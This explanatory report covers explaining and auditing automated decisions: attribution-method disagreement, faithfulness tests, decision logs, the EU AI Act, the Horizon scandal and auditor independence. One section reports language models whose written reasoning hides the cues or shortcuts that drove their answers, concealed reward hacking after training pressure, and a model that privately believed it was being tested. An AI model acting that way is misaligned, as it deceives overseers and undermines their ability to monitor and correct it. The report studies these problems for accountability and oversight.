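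LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated it on the same data. That noise could hide a real change, so LIME isn't necessarily steadier just because its figures moved beyond their own noise in only two of the six conditions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise reports better stability with SHAP than with LIME. If an applicant complains and the explanation is recomputed, LIME might give a different answer simply because the software drew new random samples.

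Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four benchmarks. Methods that practitioners widely treat as interchangeable had a median rank correlation below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two methods ranked the features identically, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated.

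Using the same explanation method throughout does not remove the problem either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of model whose predictions agree, and finds that the attributions differ. A bank that replaces one type of model with another could therefore approve and refuse the same people but give them different reasons.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a good defence of the methods, which is that many of them compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. Disagreement is informative only when the methods explain the same output, use the same reference point and alter the data in the same way. The paper also cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of attractive properties at once, including completeness, which means that the contributions add up to the whole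 change in output. Better software will therefore not settle every disagreement.

This answers the criticism that the methods are broken, but it does little to help a refused applicant. A refusal notice presents its reasons as definitive, without indicating which of several possible questions they answer. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) warn in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* that organisations can also manipulate explanations, for example by choosing afterwards whichever method makes the model look least biased.

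### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers have devised many numerical tests of whether an explanation is faithful, but these tests can conflict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

A sufficiency test keeps only the features named in an explanation and checks whether the model still reaches the same decision. A comprehensiveness test deletes those features and checks whether the model's confidence in the decision falls. The two tests can conflict. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.90 probability of refusal, and one explanation attributes this to missed payments while another attributes it to high debt. One explanation could do better on the sufficiency test and the other on the comprehensiveness test.

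| Information left in the record | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 |
| Only the missed payments | 0.60 |
| Only the high debt | 0.30 |
| Everything except the missed payments | 0.80 |
| Everything except the high debt | 0.65 |

"Missed payments" is the better explanation on sufficiency, because that feature alone preserves more of the probability. "High debt" is better on comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the probability by 0.25, compared with 0.10 for missed payments. This can happen when debt affects the prediction mainly in combination with something else in the file.

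The remaining test, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a number. The tester alters the record in many ways, uses those numbers to predict how much the output should change each time, and averages the squared errors. An explanation can have a low average error and still give the wrong prediction for the one change that matters to the applicant.

Some researchers have concluded from such conflicts that the tests are too unreliable to use. Shanklin and colleagues take a more moderate view, arguing that "faithful" leaves open what claim about the model an explanation expresses, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. An organisation has to make these choices and justify them for its own setting.

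They apply this to a procedure that a US bank proposed for refusal notices, which ranks possible sets of reasons by their average Shapley contributions. The form of the notice, the rules on its content and the purpose of disclosure support some of the bank's choices but leave others unresolved. They argue that mathematical elegance does not settle the remaining choices.

Comprehensiveness seems the more useful of the two deletion tests for someone deciding whether to dispute an entry in a credit file, because it shows what would happen if the entry were removed. Sufficiency would be more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a lender treats one factor as enough for refusal.

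### Whether explanations help people decide

A faithful explanation may still fail to improve anyone's judgement. In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. A deliberately biased model cut accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The main reason to show explanations to a human reviewer is to help them notice when the model is wrong, and the heat maps did little to help clinicians do so.

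Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

These experiments concern users, who have to decide whether to trust an output. Ruth had the easier task of recognising that $2,140 was not her income, which she knew better than the lender did. Evidence that showing doctors heat maps fails to correct their mistakes therefore does little to justify withholding specific facts from affected people. It gives more reason to doubt an organisation that offers "a human reviews every decision, with explanations" as its main safeguard.

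### Whether to use opaque models at all

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, it would be a copy of the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it is right for 90 percent of applicants, the other 10 percent receive false reasons and have no way of knowing it.

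Rudin also argues that readable models are no less accurate than opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary American system that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. Officials can also check for typing errors more easily with the short list, because COMPAS uses more than a hundred pieces of information, any of which may be mistyped.

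The logical part of this argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which approximate a model. It is weaker against a statement about one decision. For example, "You would have passed with an income of $2,350" can be exactly true even if nobody understands the model, and the lender can confirm it by running the model again with that income.

The reply about accuracy also has some force. Nobody has a short list of rules that analyses X-rays or free text as well as a neural network. In credit, Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a conventional scorecard gives the use of 85 percent of available credit the same value whether the applicant has fifteen years of clean history or two years with recent arrears. They simulated data in which the effect of file age changed direction with credit use. The traditional measure often missed this effect, whereas estimates from gradient-boosted trees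 recovered it. A developer could add the combination to a scorecard by hand, but would have to find it first. Lost accuracy also harms applicants, because lenders using a cruder model refuse some people who would have repaid.

Baeza-Yates and Matthews take a position between these. They write that explainability "may be just as important as accuracy", especially in public policy, and that a more explainable system may be preferable where the impact is high. They also observe that the best system to operate is rarely the most accurate one. But they do not prohibit opaque models for any use.

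Their position would be more useful if it put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use an opaque model. Before a bank or county deploys such a model to make decisions about people, it could build the best readable model it can, test both on the same past cases, and publish the difference. If the opaque model is no better, there is little excuse for using it. If it is better, the organisation can say how many wrong decisions it avoids and whether that is worth giving people less reliable reasons. Readability needs testing too, since a scorecard with 400 characteristics is no easier for a caseworker to follow than a neural network.

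### Whether a language model's reasoning is an explanation

Large language models can give reasons for their decisions in plain English, but nothing guarantees that those reasons describe the computation behind the decisions. If a recruiter uses a model to screen applications and asks why it rejected a candidate, the model generates a fluent new answer from the conversation. That answer may be the kind of after-the-fact rationalisation that the ACM committees warned about.

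Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, often called a chain of thought, is better evidence. The model uses this text as it produces the answer, so the text can influence the result. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate steps, those steps are likely to matter. But the model may also respond to things it never mentions.

Researchers test for this by planting a cue in the prompt. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to multiple-choice prompts, for instance by making (A) the right answer in every worked example. These features lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percent on a set of 13 tasks, and the written reasoning almost never mentioned them. Instead, the models produced plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

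Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint at the answer, then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint in the cases where it had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated, but the test works on any model. A recruiter who suspects that a candidate's name affects the result could use it.

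Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

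The model did not become more honest in its work. Features of solutions associated with such cheating became 26 percent more common during the run, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, although this was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. An organisation that trains its model to keep embarrassing statements out of its reasoning may be destroying its best evidence of how the model misbehaves.

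Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark did not yet exist. High control weakens the assumption that a model could not conceal anything, though it does not show that the model does so.

### Reading the model's internals

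If the written reasoning is incomplete, researchers can try to read the computation itself. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability research tries to establish what they mean. (This is a broader use of the word than in the 2022 ACM statement.)

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). For years the team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them down into comprehensible parts, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The change is urgent partly because more of the models' thinking now happens without appearing in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude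 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Translating activations into ordinary language is more promising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one copy of a language model describes a set of activations in words and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

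However, training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could help the second copy rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt. According to Lindsey, tools of this kind now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools can give an investigator a lead, but their output is not yet enough evidence to tell a rejected job applicant that a particular line in her CV decided the outcome.

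Researchers disagree about how far interpretability can go. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Smith and seven colleagues, describes a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Cammarata is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that nobody can read a network without untangling them first. Cammarata traces much of the original evidence to ordinary flaws in an early image model and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, each neuron is only one component, and explaining a refusal requires showing how the components combined to produce it.

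### Checks before an explanation goes out

A lender or agency can already catch many false explanations with simple tests. The most direct test is to change the factor the explanation names and rerun the same version of the model. If Ruth's notice says that an income of $2,350 would have secured the loan, the model should return an approval at $2,350 and a refusal at $2,349. The lender should also change factors the notice leaves out. If changing only the ZIP code reverses the refusal, the notice has omitted something important.

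The altered record has to describe a possible applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, credit limit and utilisation as one block, because utilisation is balance divided by limit. If a tester halves the balance but leaves the limit and utilisation unchanged, the record describes someone who cannot exist, and the model's output proves little. With a language model, the tester should run both the original and the altered version many times, since the output may vary even when the input does not.

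Next, the organisation can produce a second explanation with another method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises confirming first that both methods explain the same output and divide the data into the same features, and then comparing how each treats absent features. If the explanations still differ, the organisation should find out why before sending either. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong if they share an unsuitable reference group. It also helps to run a method such as LIME several times and reject any reason that does not appear in every run.

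In the most demanding check, the tester builds a model whose reasons are known, runs the explanation software on it, and counts how often the software identifies those reasons correctly. For the scorecard applicant, it should return minus 50 for missed payments, minus 20 for the short history and plus 15 for income, measured from the 650 starting point. For the debt-and-history rule, it should show that both features mattered. A lender worried about Ruth's case could build a test model that refuses people because of their ZIP codes and see whether the software attributes the refusals to income.

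Software that succeeds on a simple test model may still fail on the real one, which may be far more complicated. Failure on the test model is more conclusive, since software that cannot find a reason the tester planted is unfit for writing refusal notices. Until the lender replaces the software, it can still give applicants their recorded data and any counterfactual that a rerun has confirmed.

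## Keeping records so that a decision can be re-examined

Baeza-Yates and Matthews ask managers to ensure that "data, models, algorithms, and decisions are recorded" so that an auditor can replicate a result when somebody suspects or alleges harm. The ACM committees also recommend a log of errors and fixes, which may show that a fault found in one person's case had already affected others.

### The record of one decision

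In the home-care example, the allowance fell from 30 hours a week to 18 because somebody mistyped the resident's age, and the caseworker's letter blamed improved mobility. A complete record of that decision might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | Age 47, mobility score 3, lives alone | Did the formula work from correct facts? |
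| Data source | Paper assessment of 2 March, typed in by clerk 12 | Where did the error enter, and which other files might contain it? |
| Model version | Formula 4.2 | Which formula should an auditor rerun? |
| Settings | Band boundaries in force in March | Had somebody moved a threshold? |
| Output | 18 hours | Did the county follow the formula or depart from it? |
| Confidence | Low, one point below the next band | Did the case need a closer look? |
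| What the user saw | "18 hours", with no age and no warning | Could the caseworker have noticed the mistake? |
| What the user did | Accepted after 40 seconds, no changes | Did a person exercise any judgement? |
| Notice sent | Letter of 9 March citing improved mobility | Did the resident receive the true reason? |

The input is the easiest field to lose. Suppose a clerk corrects the age to 74 in the county's database in June. An auditor who reruns the formula from the database in July gets 30 hours and may conclude that nothing is wrong. With the copy from March, the auditor can run the formula with an age of 47 and get 18 hours, then run it with 74 and get 30. This proves that the wrong age caused the cut, and the paper form shows that the clerk mistyped it.

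The two fields about the user keep the county from blaming the wrong person. Baeza-Yates and Matthews say that systems should indicate their confidence in each output and that humans should intervene when it is low. Here the software calculated a warning, but the caseworker's screen did not display it. The forty seconds are also legally relevant, because in Europe the GDPR's right to an explanation depends on whether a person really took part in the decision.

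### Why a rerun can give a different result

A points formula gives the same total every time for the same inputs, but a machine-learning model's results are harder to reproduce because organisations retrain the model on new data and often replace the old version. The developer needs to keep every version that was used to make decisions, along with the code that prepared its data, since the same model can give a different answer if, for example, that code rounds incomes differently.

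A deployer that rents a model over the internet cannot keep a copy, and the vendor may patch or retrain the model without changing its name. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, advise deployers to log the exact release and how they obtained it. This record identifies the model, but the deployer can rerun it only while the vendor still offers it. A deployer could ask for a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of changes and keeps old versions available for as long as people can challenge decisions. Without such a contract, it cannot promise the replication that the ACM committees ask for.

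A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The deployer therefore has to log the settings that control this choice as well as the prompt. Even then, identical requests can produce different answers. If an employer reruns a rejected CV 100 times and the model rejects it 70 times, the reruns don't exactly reproduce the original decision, but they show that it depended partly on chance, which the candidate has good reason to want to know.

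Many systems also look up documents before they answer. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary bank whose mortgage assistant retrieves current rates and eligibility rules. If the bank reruns a March conversation in November to investigate it, the assistant will retrieve November's rules. The bank needs the passages the assistant retrieved in March, or a dated copy of the whole collection.

Agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as searching files and sending messages, combine all these problems. If each of 20 steps independently has a 95 percent chance of going the same way again, the chance of repeating the whole run is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Some actions, such as emailing a former employer, cannot be repeated because they have already had their effect. An auditor can instead check one step at a time, giving the agent the recorded results of its earlier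 actions and seeing what it does next. This requires a log of every action and its result.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An organisation under investigation may be tempted to edit its records. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable, though it does not prevent them. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 256-bit fingerprints.

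A much simpler rule shows how the chain works. It starts with 10. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the number of hours awarded and keeps the last two digits. The county logs three decisions, and somebody later changes the first from 18 hours to 30.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 18 hours, later changed to 30 | 3 × 10 + 18 = 48 | 3 × 10 + 30 = 60 |
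| 25 hours | 3 × 48 + 25 = 169, so 69 | 3 × 60 + 25 = 205, so 05 |
| 12 hours | 3 × 69 + 12 = 219, so 19 | 3 × 5 + 12 = 27 |

If the forger changes only the entry, it no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 48. If the forger recalculates the whole chain, the last fingerprint becomes 27, and an auditor who noted 19 in March will see the difference. With this toy rule, a forger could easily alter another entry to bring the last fingerprint back to 19, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

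The auditor's note is essential because, if the county holds the only copy of the log, it can rebuild the chain from any point undetected. It can also delete the newest entries, because the remaining shorter chain is still consistent. Somebody outside the county must therefore receive the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. Ojewale and colleagues suggest an external timestamping service or, where several organisations are involved, a ledger run by a neutral party.

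Even an intact chain does not prove that its entries are true or that every decision was logged. If the clerk types 47 by mistake, the log will preserve 47, and only a comparison with something outside the log, such as the resident's paper form, will expose the error.

Kareem and Çeliktaş propose a more elaborate scheme with the same limit. For each decision, the lender signs a packet containing the applicant's data, the prediction, the explanation and the version of the lender's policy. The lender groups the packets' fingerprints into a tree, so that an auditor can check one packet among 10,000 by working through three levels. The lender cannot later replace its explanation with a more flattering one without detection. But Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that the lender is honest. If it signed a false packet, the scheme would protect that packet from later changes in the same way.

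### What the EU AI Act requires

For the high-risk systems in Annex III, the AI Act's record-keeping duties begin on 2 December 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* notes.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Developer | Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
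| 18 | Developer | Keep the documentation available to authorities for 10 years |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |

These duties require less than the nine-field record. According to the text of the Act in activeMind.legal's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and allow deployers to monitor its operation. Re-examining an individual decision is not among these purposes. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A developer could probably comply without logging what the caseworker saw.

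The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. For these systems, according to *Article 12 record keeping*, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Draft compliance notes in BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, however, present a similar list as the minimum for high-risk systems generally.

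Six months is also too short for many disputes. CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet was still in the courts more than five years after she first won. An authority that investigates a system in its second year might find the developer's complete design documentation but no log of what the system did to anyone. The deployer must also keep only the logs "under its control", which leaves another gap when a vendor hosts the system. The vendor may hold the model's inputs and outputs, while only the deployer knows what its staff did with them. The deployer needs a case number shared with the vendor and a contractual right to obtain the vendor's records.

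Organisations cannot lawfully keep everything for ever, because the GDPR requires them to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask for erasure, although an organisation may keep data it needs for legal claims. A county could therefore keep each decision record until the deadlines for appeals and lawsuits have passed, and longer if a dispute is under way.

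Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata rather than raw text where possible, and storing hashes or redacted summaries that point to fuller logs with stricter access. But nobody can rerun a decision from a hash. Hashes of simple facts also offer little privacy, since anyone can hash every age from 0 to 120 and see which one matches. It is better to encrypt the full record, put a hash of the encrypted version in the chain, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The chain then remains intact, but nobody can read the personal data.

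Records of what staff saw and did raise a different privacy problem. A manager could use the caseworker's 40 seconds to set productivity targets. Ojewale and colleagues warn against letting logs legitimise surveillance of workers, and say that access to the logs should also be recorded.

### The Post Office Horizon case

For years, courts in Britain convicted people who could not see the records of the faulty system used as evidence against them. Fujitsu built Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. The system sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office accused the subpostmasters who ran the branches of taking the money. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a computer that was not operating properly.

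Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log, which described faults in Horizon and how to deal with them. To defend herself, a subpostmaster needed both this log and her branch's detailed transaction data, so that an expert could check whether a known fault explained her shortfall. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly sought disclosure about Horizon before a jury convicted her of theft in 2010. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the error log even in *Bates v Post Office*, the civil case that 555 subpostmasters brought against it. In December 2019, after experts for both sides had examined such records, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

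The missing records were more damaging because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected the output. In 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which was reviewing section 69, that the rule was "somewhat onerous", as Computer Weekly revealed in 2021. Parliament repealed section 69 in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the presumption has applied since then.

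A defendant can in principle rebut the presumption, but Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that subpostmasters without IT or forensic accounting skills could not do so in practice. They also needed evidence of faults, which was held by the opposing side or by organisations working for it. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

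The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. BCS, the professional body for computing, reported the ministry's view that the miscarriages of justice came from deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence. That view is a fair argument against simply restoring section 69, because a Fujitsu employee could have signed a statement that Horizon worked properly. But the presumption made concealment easier, since prosecutors did not have to open the logs to prove their case. A duty to disclose known faults together with any computer-generated evidence would deal with both problems.

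Ministers also objected that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence, so changing the burden of proof could cause long delays. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, replied that if such evidence is so pervasive, it cannot remain above the law. One possible solution, raised as a question in the call for evidence, is to treat text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software generates. A prosecutor could then produce a text message without proving that the phone worked, but would need evidence to support a shortfall that software had calculated.

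Reform made limited progress in 2026. Chakrabarti withdrew an amendment to restore section 69 in February and brought back a revised version in March. Peers then described a government plan to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron called it a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant would challenge a glitch without proper access to the system. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 on 8 May, according to UK Parliament. The presumption appears to have survived.

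In the same debate, Lord Beamish described Capture, the faulty floppy-disk system that some branches used before Horizon. When he first raised it, the Post Office said it had no information about it, so campaigners pieced the details together. By March 2026 the first Capture conviction had reached the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was pursuing the case. Capture defendants may find that nobody kept the records they need, whereas Horizon defendants suffered because others withheld records that existed.

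### Audit trails and a right to evidence

The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose for language models would have preserved some of this history. They argue that published accounts of a model describe it at only one moment, while developers' own tools record technical changes but often omit who approved them and why. Their log therefore records human decisions and technical events in one sequence. If a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, an investigator can see which prompt was in use, who approved the release and whether anyone had waived a check.

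This is a sensible design, and their prototype shows that developers can add it to common software with little code. But they have not tested whether it helps auditors or changes how organisations behave, and they acknowledge that a sequence of events does not establish what caused what. By default, the prototype's record of each conversation is mainly hashes and technical details, so an investigator who wants to know what the customer read would still need a separate, fuller log.

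Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, starts from the person affected by the decision. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has a limited explanation, but she cannot check the score, compare it with other people's or test what would change it. Stewart argues for keeping the duty to explain and adding evidentiary rights, chiefly a right for people to submit altered versions of their own case and see the results.

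A rejected applicant could request this within 30 days and make up to 50 queries, without seeing the model's internals. The organisation would have to use the model version that made the decision and keep logs for three years, and missing evidence would count against it. In Stewart's example, Maria, aged 58, scores 0.42, below the employer's threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, so the employer must justify the difference. If the employer had chosen which counterfactual to disclose, it might never have mentioned the graduation year.

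Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. Among the 120 that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Settlements of $50,000 or more count as successes. Among people with evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to how often they succeeded.

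These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Lawyers take on strong cases and drop weak ones, so, as Stewart acknowledges, a strong case may explain both the access and the victory. One researcher did all the coding, and another table counts 13 failed or successful cases without access, not 11. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such plaintiffs were more likely to win anyway. He also recorded full access in six lawsuits against online platforms, although courts dismissed at least two of them, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*, before the plaintiffs could demand the companies' documents.

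The case for the right does not depend on these numbers. Ruth Hanley could have entered her true income of $2,410 and seen the refusal change to an approval. But an organisation could program its system to behave better during tests than in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions. To address this, Stewart proposes unannounced testing by regulators and mandatory logs of any difference between the test and live modes.

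The limit of 50 queries suits a credit model that always gives the same answer to the same input, but it would allow few tests of a language model whose answers vary between runs. If a job candidate needs 20 runs of each version of her CV to distinguish a real effect from chance, she can compare the original with only one altered version.

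## Choosing the auditor and giving enough access

A job candidate who reruns her CV with a different graduation year can learn whether the original year kept her from getting an interview, but finding out whether the employer's model marks down everyone over 55 takes hundreds of cases and someone who knows how to compare them. An auditor can do this. The value of the audit depends on whom the auditor answers to, what they may examine, and whether they can publish the findings.

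### Who does the auditing

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Low, because the organisation employs the auditors | Potentially everything | Only what management approves |
| Hired outside firm | Depends on the contract and on how much the firm wants repeat business | Whatever the contract grants | Usually needs the client's consent |
| Regulator | Independent of the company, though not always of politicians | Whatever the law lets it demand | Set by law, often with limits on trade secrets |
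| Uninvited outsider, such as a journalist or academic | High | What any customer can see, unless a court orders more | Free to publish, at some legal risk |

Internal auditors can test a system before anyone uses it, when faults are cheapest to fix. But a manager who dislikes their findings can suppress them. An internal review should be called an audit only if the auditors report to someone other than the people who built or bought the system. In the home-care example, they could report to the county's elected board instead of the programme director.

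A regulator can demand information that other auditors have to request. The Austrian data protection authority, for example, ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain a credit score. But a regulator has to recruit people who understand machine learning, often in competition with the companies it examines.

Outsiders have found faults that no client had asked anyone to look for. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software and found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for dark-skinned women, against 0.8 percent for light-skinned men. Matthews, who reports these figures, also writes that some software vendors resist such work by forbidding customers, in their terms of service, to publish test results without permission. Others have sued researchers under American laws on computer misuse and copyright.

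More independent auditors tend to have less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe a range from a few evaluators embedded in a company, with significant access, to a large body of third-party auditors who are more independent but see less. An organisation can combine auditors from different points on this range. The county could have its own staff test the formula before launch, bring in an outside auditor every year, and publish enough about the formula for a university or newspaper to check the work of both.

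### When the audited party picks and pays

Suppose a company that sells recruitment software asks two firms to quote for an audit. One proposes to analyse 10,000 real hiring decisions, and the other to read the company's documentation and interview two engineers. The second audit is cheaper, faster and less likely to embarrass the company, so the company chooses it. It can then truthfully advertise that its software has passed an independent audit.

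The conflict of interest here works without anyone lying. Firms that find less trouble win more business, so stricter firms must either relax their methods or lose clients. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary for the trade outlet Federal News Network, similarly argues in its summary that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. The writer has a commercial interest in rules that prevent undercutting, but the economic reasoning is sound.

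The best evidence on how to choose an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. These firms tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central pool and had some of the readings repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

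The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to audit than software, because a second person can measure emissions from the same chimney. Checking an auditor's opinion of a hiring model may mean repeating much of the audit.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, proposes milder remedies, recommending that auditors disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. She points out that an auditor's objectivity is doubtful if the same firm helped design the controls being audited. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she is an interested party, and accreditation would favour firms like hers. Her proposals would also leave the developer free to choose its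 auditor.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose fees and other business with the client | Readers can judge how far to trust the report | Little money, but the incentive to please the client remains |
| Ban auditors from advising the companies they audit | Nobody assesses their own work | Fewer available experts in a field that has few |
| Accredit auditors and review samples of their work | Incompetent firms lose their standing | Fees and delay, which weigh most on small auditors and small developers |
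| Have a regulator or a lottery assign the auditor | Leniency no longer wins business | A public body to run the scheme, and sometimes an auditor who does not know the technology |
| Pay auditors from a fund that all developers finance | No client can withhold the fee | Arguments over each developer's share, and less pressure to keep audits cheap |

Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund reduce the conflict of interest most, but are also the hardest to set up without legislation. A public agency that buys software could get part of the benefit through its contract. The county could require the vendor to give access to an auditor the county picks, and include the vendor's share of the audit's cost in the purchase price. The county also has reasons to want a favorable audit of a system it has already bought, so the contract should let the auditor publish the findings.

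### What each level of access reveals

Black-box access lets auditors see only a system's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets them see the model's internal workings. Neither term covers some of the most useful sources, such as the developer's documents and the people who wrote them.

| The auditor gets | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|
| Decisions on cases the auditor submits | Does the lender approve men more often than women? Does changing only the ZIP code reverse a refusal? |
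| The scores or probabilities behind the decisions | How close was each refusal to the pass mark? |
| The model's internals | Did this answer really come from this input? Does the model process a statement as false while asserting it? |
| Training data | Did the developer leave out people like those the system now assesses? Did the model learn from biased past decisions? |
| Documents and logs | Which version made the decision? Did anyone report this fault before, and who decided to carry on? |
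| Staff | Why did they choose this pass mark? What do the documents leave out? |

Each row adds something the others may lack. For example, an interview cannot replace records, because staff forget things and may protect themselves.

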